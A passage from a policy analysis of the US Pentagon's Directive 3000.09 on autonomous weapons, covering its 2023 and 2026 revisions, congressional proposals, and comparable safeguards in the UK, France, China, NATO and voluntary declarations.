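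A waiver does not need Congress's approval, and forces could use the weapon for up to 30 days before the committees are notified. The duty to report waivers applies under "any successor directive", so the rewrite that the president ordered in June 2026 cannot end that duty just by renumbering the policy. But if the rewrite abolished the senior review, the deputy secretary would have no requirement to waive, and the committees would receive no notices.

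## How United States policy has changed since 2012

Directive 3000.09 hardly changed in its first ten years. The Department of Defense reissued it in 2017, but Human Rights Watch notes that this version made no substantive changes. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and in June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it again.

### The 2023 reissue

The first version of Directive 3000.09 reached the Pentagon's ten-year limit for directives in November 2022. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also attributes the update to changes in the department and in the world. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the new text, said it would help the United States lead in safety as well as in developing and deploying new systems.

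Michael Horowitz, who presented the revision, called the changes minor clarifications and refinements. Human Rights Watch objected to many of them but agreed that they did not radically change the policy. Scharre (2023) pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated edition of the new text, that the rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" had not changed. He thought changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats have built their position in the UN talks around that phrase.

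Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. The 2012 directive used the term without defining it, so a manufacturer could have argued that all tanks of one model were a specific target group and that a drone hunting them was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules out that argument. The department also clarified that a modified weapon may need a new review. Human Rights Watch links this to criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

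These changes tightened the policy. It was loosened by other changes, such as dropping the clause on lost communications and widening the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. It is harder to judge whether the changes to definitions and verbs tightened or loosened the policy.

### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

The 2023 definition of "failure" requires only "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, not weapons that never engage. Scharre takes this to mean only that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. It cannot have expected that in 2012 either, since no weapon meets that standard. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right result for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

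The words "acceptable levels" in the 2023 definition matter more than the remark about never engaging, because they weaken the safeguard. Engineers who have reached the acceptable level have no further duty to improve. Suppose two guidance programs would both let a drone do its job, but one hits the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and the other once in 5,000. Minimising failures would ordinarily mean choosing the second program. If officials have decided that one in 1,000 is acceptable, the 2023 definition also allows the first.

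The department also changed its definition of "unintended engagement". In 2012 the term meant force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that operators did not intend to target. It now means force "against" persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out unintended harm to anything the weapon was not aiming at, such as civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The wording gives some support to both views, because the new definition no longer requires damage but may exclude incidental harm that the old one covered.

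| Event | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A missile destroys a friendly aircraft | Covered | Covered |
| A missile attacks a friendly aircraft and misses | Not covered, because it does no damage | Covered |
| A strike on the right target damages a house next door, within the limits the commander accepted | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| The same strike does far more damage than the law of war allows | Covered | Covered as excessive collateral damage |

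The new definition improves on the old one by counting misses. The second missile that the cruiser Gettysburg fired in 2024 passed just behind a Navy jet, and a safety system that ignored such an event would lose a useful warning. The only damage the new definition leaves out is damage that commanders had already accepted. On balance, the change does not weaken the safeguard much, and it may help testers who count dangerous mistakes whether or not anyone gets hurt.

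### From "shall" to "will"

The 2023 text has "will" where the 2012 text had "shall". Human Rights Watch observes that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" suggests that something is certain to happen. The Pentagon official said that nobody had intended to change the meaning and that the department's style guide forbids "shall". That explanation is convincing, because the guide applies to all such documents.

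The directive uses "must" in the rule on senior approval but "will" in the rule on human judgment. Pentagon lawyers are unlikely to accept an argument that only "must" creates a duty, because that reading would turn most of the directive into predictions.

The verb "will" is a bigger problem in the sentence on testing, training and doctrine, where "will provide sufficient confidence" replaced "ensure". Human Rights Watch reads this as suggesting that a weapon is robust enough once the measures are complete. For example, a service might run every required test on a drone that fails a fifth of them. If "will" is a command, the service has not complied, because the results give little confidence, but if it is a prediction, the service could claim to have met the requirement by running the tests.

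When a weapon needs senior approval, the reviewers should notice the failed tests. Exempt weapons don't get this review, so the loose wording could do more harm there. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the new text and none in the old. The addition of that phrase and the new meaning of "minimising" probably weaken the safeguards more than the other changes in wording.

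### The AI ethical principles

The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Scharre says it was unclear how they related to the directive. The 2023 version makes them apply to AI in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
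- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The principle of reliability adds the most to the older safeguards. If engineers had tested a program for counting trucks in reconnaissance photographs, the department would have to define the new use and test the program for it before putting it in a weapon to choose which trucks to attack. The principle of equity is vaguer, but it could matter if most of the training images came from one region and the software misidentified civilian vehicles elsewhere.

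The principles strengthen the directive by adding duties without removing any. However, they contain no figures, and the October 2026 audit found much of the related work unfinished. The drafters copied the principles into the directive in full, so they would remain there if a defense secretary withdrew the 2020 memorandum, although a rewrite of the directive could remove them.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

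In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by KJZZ. It also called for contracts that allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of AI models. Under such a contract, a supplier cannot forbid a military use that the law permits.

The directive is stricter than the law in several respects. The senior review, the interface requirements and much of the testing are required only by Pentagon policy, so the military could break all these rules and still use a weapon lawfully. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, commanders must still follow the directive, but the contract gives the supplier no way to make them do so. The Pentagon can also change the directive without the supplier's agreement.

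The following month, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Just Security, the dispute was partly about the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A contractual ban on that use would rule out a weapon that used Claude to select its own targets, however well it had performed in tests, whereas the Pentagon's directive would let senior officials approve it.

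One good reason for a supplier to keep such a limit is that it may know more than its customer about how its model fails. A general-purpose model can also behave differently after an update, and the weapon's testers may not know what has changed. But one company's refusal is a weak safeguard for the whole force, because the Pentagon can buy a model from someone else. Some may also fairly object to a company deciding how a democracy's armed forces fight, because voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president.

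### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review of the directive every year after that.

The memorandum sets few requirements for the new text. The update must take account of rapidly changing AI, ensure that new systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. The policy does not identify which barriers are unnecessary, so an official who thinks the senior review prevents disasters and one who thinks it wastes a year could both cite the memorandum.

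The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the policy. Trump criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for human oversight, but the policy emphasises command and accountability instead. Accountability alone would not replace the directive's rule on human judgment, because a commander can be fully accountable for a weapon and still know very little about what it will hit.

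The memorandum could lead to stricter tests of robustness. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be robust "according to design requirements". The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon adopted that definition, testers would also have to try a drone built for the desert in snow, for example. Controllability, another requirement, means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is impossible once a munition without a data link is in flight.

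The memorandum's rules on suppliers bear directly on the dispute with Anthropic, although it names no company. The White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year.

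The rule on modifications supports the directive's requirement for testing after each change. If a supplier could alter a model after testing, the test results might no longer apply. Under the ban on disabling a system, however, a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the model off. The outcome would then depend on how quickly officials acted. The Army knew about the Patriot clock error two weeks before the Scud struck Dhahran in 1991, but did not fix it in time.

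Trump also rescinded a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, this reversed several oversight requirements. The new memorandum covers the intelligence agencies, but Directive 3000.09 does not, and improving the directive would not change that. Human Rights Watch had already criticised this gap in 2023 because the Central Intelligence Agency has used armed drones.

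### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers within two weeks. Besides friendly fire, Gallego was concerned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. If an enemy fed false positions to an American drone flying from a base in an allied country, and the drone hit a village there, the ally might close the base or its airspace to American forces, which would be a much larger loss than the drone. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and how it was balancing the risk against rapid adoption.

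He also asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and what protects civilians there. Finally, he asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in 2025 to speed up the adoption of drones, had anyone dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. The directive requires reviewers to consider risks to non-targets, but it does not require a development team to include a specialist in those risks.

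NOTUS reported about a week later that Gallego had received no reply. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to put reliability first and because the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. His view is more persuasive for faults that endanger American troops than for faults that mainly endanger foreign civilians. Still, Horowitz saw a role for Congress in writing human involvement in decisions about force into law.

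### No published revision by December

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had appeared in public. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no right enforceable in court. The 2023 directive remains in force unless the Pentagon has replaced it without publishing the new text.

An unpublished replacement of the directive is possible but would break with practice, since the department cleared the 2023 version for public release. The classified annex that the memorandum calls for is part of the memorandum, not the directive. Under the notification law, Congress should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

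Because of the delay, engineers already designing weapons have to work to the 2023 rules, although the next version may add or drop requirements. Yearly reviews could make this uncertainty permanent. If a drone takes four years to develop, the rules might change several times between its first senior review and its second.

Frequent reviews also have an advantage, because they allow officials to correct a vague definition without waiting ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date within six months. A review need not lead to a revision, but each revision gives officials a chance to remove a safeguard, and small deletions attract less attention than a complete rewrite.

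### Proposals to redefine autonomous weapons

Just Security recommends updating the definitions instead of a complete overhaul. It wants the Pentagon to specify how closely bounded a "specific target group" must be, using difficult cases such as the scattered tank formation. It also wants the directive to cover AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Human judgment is a weaker safeguard in a strike if software has already chosen the options the commander sees.

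The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, proposes a broader definition in *Defining Autonomy*. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon is any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The center argues that the important decisions are moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once.

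Armies have a strong reason to adopt such software because it can reduce the number of people needed to operate drones, though only by taking over some of the decisions those people make. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need thousands of people.

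A program could assign 100 targets to 100 drones, each of which then flies to its target and attacks. A manufacturer might argue that the drones are not autonomous because none of them selects a target, and that the program is not a weapon because it carries no explosives. Under the 2023 directive, an operator must be "a person", so drones that take their targets from a program would not count as semi-autonomous. But they count as autonomous only if the program and the drones together form one weapon system. The directive does not settle whether they do, but the CSIS definition would.

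It would not cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve. NOTUS reports that Claude and similar models help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the mistake to the data, which was reportedly outdated, and not to Claude. Neither the current definition of an autonomous weapon nor the CSIS one would address this kind of error, because it occurs in the choice of target.

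CSIS also favours wider definitions, for a different reason from most critics of the Pentagon. It wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, to own the software that directs its drones, and to start experimenting now. Bringing that software under the directive would subject it to rules on human judgment and testing, but the Pentagon could widen the definition and loosen the review in the same document.

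### The Senate committee's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after the presidential memorandum. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also contains safeguards that go further than those in the directive.

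| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A feature of operator-supervised weapons only | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Termination | Operators can stop supervised weapons; other weapons must stop or get operator input if they cannot keep to their limits | Systems must include methods for intervention or termination |
| Manual control | No specific rule | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control |
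| Records | Relevant personnel must be able to audit technologies and data sources | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Services must monitor fielded weapons for changes that call for new tests | A repository must track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy | A legal requirement |

The supervision rule would be the largest change if read literally. A radar-hunting munition without a data link could not comply after launch, because nobody could watch it or call it off. The Pentagon might argue that choosing the search area and time limit counts as supervision. If Congress accepted that, the supervision rule would add little to the existing rule on human judgment. Otherwise, the United States could no longer field autonomous weapons that operate out of contact with their operators.

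Fail-safe manual control suits a gun on a ship, where a sailor can take over, but it works badly for a drone that has lost its link, because the operator cannot take control when a fallback is most needed. Designers would still have to choose whether the drone returns, waits or crashes, and the clause, as the Arms Control Association describes it, does not specify which.

Records of target selection would help investigators distinguish a software fault from an operator's mistake. But a munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the record before impact, possibly despite jamming. Designers could have it send a short summary when it selects a target, which would at least preserve the reason for the attack.

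The incident repository may be the most useful of these proposals for preventing repeated failures. The South African army, for instance, had not heard about the earlier gun failure abroad before its own accident in 2007. A shared American database would make each service more likely to hear what another had already learned. It could also record near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. However, it would depend on crews reporting mistakes that could damage their careers.

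Writing the senior review into law would also prevent a defense secretary from abolishing it in a new directive. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Separately, the committee would ban using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

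None of this was law by early December. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to begin considering it in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, which was also in dispute.

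Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, which would give his clauses a powerful sponsor in the next Congress. But a new bill could take most of another year, and Trump could veto it. The Pentagon could finish its rewrite in the meantime without those clauses.

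### Who would oversee the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 with "service-like authorities", including powers over purchasing. If Congress does not provide these authorities, the defense secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

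Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the office preparing the command can already help shape testing priorities across the services and is to develop a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A single office could spread good test methods and notice when two services buy drones with the same fault. But its main task is to get more autonomous systems into use, so it has a reason to treat a slow or inconvenient trial as an obstacle. An independent test office is therefore more important, but the existing one has lost much of its staff.

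The 2023 directive would apply to the new command, as it does to every part of the department, but some of its procedures would need updating. The directive lists the military services, Special Operations Command, the defence agencies and certain support bodies as the organisations that can ask the working group whether a weapon needs senior review. A new combatant command that bought its own drones would not be on that list.

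Congress will have some influence over the command even if it passes no new law. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, four days after the new Congress convenes, so a committee led by Reed would probably hold the confirmation hearing. Senators could then ask the nominee which version of the directive the command will follow.

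## Safeguards adopted by other states, NATO and voluntary declarations

Other governments' public rules on autonomous weapons are less detailed than Directive 3000.09. The British rules are part of a general policy on military AI. France and China have explained their positions mainly to the United Nations, and dozens of states have endorsed declarations that are not legally binding.

### The United Kingdom

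The main British policy is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to defence projects that include AI, whether or not they involve weapons, so it covers software that proposes courses of action to a commander, which the American directive may exclude. An older automatic gun that only follows pre-programmed rules may fall outside the British policy because it contains no AI.

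The ministry requires "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, but not control over each attack. People exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" across a system's life, including design and planning. For each agreed use, someone must set out where people take part and who is accountable. In practice, this requirement is close to the American rule on human judgment. A radar-hunting munition without a data link could meet it if people had defined the munition's targets, search area and time limit carefully enough.

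The policy comes with no list of forbidden weapons. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that engineers could make a given concept acceptable.

British testing rules require engineers to define the conditions for which they designed the AI and show that it works throughout them. The rules are stricter than American ones in that engineers must also show that the AI behaves safely outside those conditions. A drone trained in the desert does not have to recognise tanks in snow, but testers must show that it will not attack indiscriminately there. The American directive leaves robustness to the design requirements. After each update, British testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones.

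Where AI replaces people or older technology, its developers may argue that the risk is no greater than before. But an average error rate can hide the danger of one fault shared by many identical weapons. The ministry partly addresses this by requiring teams to consider failures that spread between connected systems.

The policy's public text contains no rule on lost communications. If enemy action could push a system outside its design conditions, developers must consider carefully whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational", but the policy leaves the choice to the project team. For example, a jammed drone on its way to a howitzer might abandon the attack if designed to fail safe, or complete it if designed to fail operational.

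It requires forces to withdraw any operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds and keep it out of service until officials have reviewed it. This would ground a faulty drone model, but no clause specifically requires that an operator be able to call off a strike in progress.

The United States decides whether a weapon needs senior approval by its class, while Britain sets the level of approval by an ethical risk rating that combines likelihood and impact. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the investment committee, and the armed services and other large organisations can approve the rest. A ship's gun that the American directive exempts could therefore need high-level approval in Britain if it contained AI and had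 a high risk rating.

The weakness is that officials rate the risk that remains when every safeguard is "working as intended". If a loitering munition would be a severe risk without its geographic limit but a moderate one with it, its own service could approve it, even though the lower rating assumes that the limit never fails. The ministry says that AI in weapons merits "special attention", but referral to its central AI policy unit also appears to depend on the rating.

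British guidance on training calls for varied scenarios that include unusual cases and force crews to fall back on other ways of working, so that they learn when to trust the system. Much of this is recommended with "should" rather than required with "must". The policy also only recommends an interface that lets users understand the system's behaviour, whereas the American directive requires one.

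### France

France has renounced "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and wants a treaty to prohibit them. France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the United Nations, defines these as weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They could set their own objectives or change their mission without human approval. "Partially" autonomous weapons may also identify, select and attack targets by themselves, but only within a framework that commanders have set.

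Readers who know the American terms can easily misread the French ones. A munition that searches a defined area for enemy radars is autonomous under the American definition but only partially autonomous under the French one, so France would regulate it rather than ban it. According to War on the Rocks, fully autonomous weapons in the French sense "do not yet exist", so France gives up no current weapon by renouncing them.

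The most important French safeguard is the framework that commanders set for each mission. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), which advises the armed forces minister, recommends that commanders define the target, the limits on time and space, and the rules of engagement. It also recommends that a weapon never be able to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes. In addition, no weapon should be able to give another a mission outside the framework, which is a useful rule for swarms.

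This limits what a jammed drone may do, but how much depends on how narrowly the commander describes the target. If the framework names one howitzer, the drone cannot switch to a nearby truck just because it has lost contact with its operator. But if the framework is "any howitzer in this valley", the drone may choose a different howitzer and still be within the framework.

The committee also insists that the difference between the two classes cannot depend only on soldiers using a weapon properly, so it wants technical safeguards too, including emergency deactivation "if necessary". Such safeguards would help with weapons whose autonomy is restricted only by doctrine. The committee would also require training at every level of command and a regulated process before forces use a weapon in a new way.

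France's official position of 2024 similarly calls for testing and certification, trained operators, limits on targets, time and area, and human approval of any substantial change to a mission. It says people should remain able to monitor a weapon's reliability during deployment, but only "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". A government could use that qualification to defend a munition that nobody can contact after launch.

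### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and regulation of "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any time during its task.
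- Impossibility of termination: nobody can end the operation once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China describes the list of five characteristics as open-ended but proposes banning only weapons that have all five, which is one of 32 possible combinations of present and absent characteristics.

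The ban is so narrow that it leaves out the radar-hunting munition without a data link. That munition is lethal, works without human intervention after launch and cannot be recalled, but it attacks only signals that match its library and does not learn in flight, so it has only three of the five traits required. Russia's V2U drone would probably fall outside the ban too, even if it selects its own targets as Ukrainian intelligence claims, because selecting targets is different from killing regardless of target.

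A ban limited to autonomous weapons that kill indiscriminately would cover almost no weapons. Few armies would want a weapon that attacked regardless of its target, since it would endanger the troops who launched it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they are autonomous, so the ban would also add little to existing law.

A manufacturer could easily avoid the other traits. Engineers can freeze a weapon's software before launch so that it does not evolve. They can also add a radio command that ends the operation, and China does not require the command to work under jamming. On a literal reading, a single human intervention during the task would be enough to avoid even the autonomy trait.

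Replacing "all" with "any" would make the ban too broad, because most guided missiles are lethal and many cannot be recalled in flight, even though a person has chosen their targets. A more useful ban might cover weapons that are lethal, select their own targets and cannot be stopped. It would prohibit the radar-hunting weapon but not ordinary missiles. However, several armed forces, perhaps including China's, would then have to give up weapons they want.

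Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls the Chinese line "remarkably narrow" and finds that it did not change through the 2025 talks. Mako argues that it leaves China free to develop weapons that people only supervise. A Lawfare analysis of an earlier Chinese list with nearly the same five traits warned that banning so small a class of weapons could implicitly legitimise all others.

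China's strongest safeguard is its rule that acceptable weapons must always be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, this is stricter than the American directive, which allows weapons that nobody can contact after launch. But China proposes no rule for weapons that fit neither its acceptable nor its unacceptable category, and these include some of the most likely ones. The radar hunter, for example, is not in the acceptable category, because nobody can suspend it, or in the unacceptable one, because it discriminates between targets and does not evolve.

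China also leaves each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. Its 2022 paper calls for "comprehensive and systematic" training and for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, but contains nothing on testing, approval or lost communications. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the treaty's annual meeting that November, repeats general principles and adds no safeguards.

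### Russia and Israel

Russia's position appears in a 2022 paper on the application of international law, included in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia has told the UN talks that an operator, or a higher-level control system, should be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon. It wants each state to choose its own form of control and does not accept that the control must be direct. A "higher-level control system" could itself be software, so the rule might not ensure that a person can stop the weapon. If the V2U does attack targets of its own choosing after jamming has cut its link to its operator, probably no one could intervene.

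Israel has said in the talks that people apply judgment throughout a weapon's development, testing and approval, and in the decision to use it. This is much closer to the American standard than to human control over each attack. Israel's Harpy easily fits this description because a person decides where and when to launch it.

### The published rules compared

The table compares the three foreign policies with the American directive. "Silent" means that the published policy has no clause on the point.

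| Safeguard | United States | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of judgment | Involvement suited to the context | Commanders set the mission framework | Acceptable weapons stay under human control |
| Interface | Must be understandable and show system status | Should let users understand the system | People must understand and be able to predict the weapon | Human-machine interaction, without details |
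| Training | Compulsory, with periodic review | Compulsory; advice on unusual cases | Adequate training for commanders and operators | Comprehensive and systematic |
| Ability to stop | Operators can stop supervised weapons | Forces withdraw faulty systems from use | Emergency deactivation if necessary (advisory) | People can suspend acceptable weapons at any time |
| Lost communications | No specific clause since 2023 | Silent | Weapon cannot leave its framework by itself (advisory) | Silent |
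| Testing | Realistic trials, and retesting after changes | Tests inside and outside design conditions, and after updates | Testing and certification | Silent |
| Approval | Senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Level depends on risk rating | Formal qualification of critical functions (advisory) | Silent |

None of the four governments has a current public rule that directly specifies what a weapon must do when it loses communications. This is their clearest common gap, and jamming is among the most predictable conditions in a modern war. The American clause of 2012 came closest to such a rule. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, because an enemy could exploit a response it knew in advance. A government could still publish what the weapon must not do, such as choose a new target, without revealing whether the weapon would return, wait or continue.

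### NATO's principle of governability

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, of which "governability" deals with malfunction. It calls for appropriate human-machine interaction, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when the system behaves in unintended ways.

The NATO principle closely follows the American one of 2020 but is slightly looser. The Pentagon commits to being able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, while NATO members could choose another response, such as warning users or restricting where they deploy it. That flexibility makes sense for software that proposes targets, since people can ignore its output while engineers repair it, but it is less reassuring for an armed drone.

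NATO buys few weapons itself, so the principle's effect depends on how its members apply it. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's, yet its public policy has no clause on cancelling an attack in progress. In 2024 the ministry reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A common standard could matter a great deal in a coalition, where an American pilot's life may depend on how another country tested its air-defence software.

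### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States proposed similar safeguards to a wider group of countries. It launched a first version in The Hague in February 2023 and issued the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that November. The declaration is not legally binding and covers all military AI, not just weapons.

Four of its clauses directly concern failure. States should have senior officials oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including such weapons. They should test AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. They should also train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

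The training clause is unusual in mentioning automation bias. But it does not specify what the training should contain, so a state could comply by offering a short introductory course, which Horowitz and Kahn's evidence suggests might make the bias worse. Britain's advice to train crews on unusual cases is a better guide to effective training.

The clause on unintended behaviour calls for safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond to them, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". According to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*, the February version asked that high-consequence applications "be capable of being deactivated". The November version is looser because it makes deactivation only one example of a response. This makes it easier to apply to munitions that nobody can contact, and so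 easier for armed forces that use such munitions to endorse.

Support grew quickly at first. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports 47 endorsing states shortly after the final text appeared, and the Congressional Research Service gives 58 as of 27 November 2024.

It is unclear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The Congressional Research Service listed it in March 2026 and recorded no withdrawal, but its count of endorsers predates Donald Trump's return to office. Vergun's article remains on an Air Force website, which carries a notice that staff have removed material to match the president's orders. This is weak evidence of continued support, because staff may have overlooked the article.

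The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 will be a better test, since endorsing states promise to implement the declaration's measures. If the Pentagon abolished senior review of autonomous weapons without other senior oversight to replace it, the United States would break its pledge, even without announcing a withdrawal. Shortening the review would not necessarily break it, because the declaration calls for senior officials to oversee such weapons, not to approve each one.

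### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produce voluntary texts. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), more than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support.

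The new text, *Pathways to Action*, is meant to turn earlier principles into action and is the most practical of the summit documents. REAIM (2026) calls for a structured period of training and familiarisation before people use a system in operations. This could have helped the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, which had operated little with its carrier group. The document also calls on states to consider fatigue when deciding how much human involvement is needed, keep audit trails, report incidents, and link each system to the uses for which they have tested it.

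Its clauses on malfunction and interfaces are much weaker. States should "recognise the need to consider" the risks of unanticipated, emergent behaviour, which a government could do without changing any of its weapons. The text invites industry to address problems with user interfaces but sets no requirements for the interfaces themselves. It does not mention automation bias and, unlike the 2023 declaration, has no clause on deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways.

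On the day, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the declaration, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. The list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel.

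Eight of NATO's 32 members are also missing from the list. They include the United States and four countries that border Russia: Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Fear of Russia may be a reason but does not fully explain their absence, since Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

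Accounts differ on whether China ever supported the summits' texts. RSIS lists it among the endorsers in 2023 but not in 2024. The Reuters report does not include China in either year. RSIS's account is more convincing because Reuters treats the two summits together and uses the title of the Seoul document. If RSIS is right, the 2026 text was the first that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

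RSIS does not think this makes the summits irrelevant, because middle powers began them and could continue them. It is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit. Several states that endorsed the 2026 text build or use armed drones in large numbers, and a common system for reporting incidents among the endorsing states would be valuable even without the largest powers. The text includes a request for such reporting at the national level but does not create a shared database.

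### What is known about compliance

None of the voluntary texts provides for inspections or penalties. States that endorse the 2023 declaration promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement it, and each state decides what is appropriate. An endorsement therefore shows that a government accepts the principles but is not evidence that it has changed its weapons or training.

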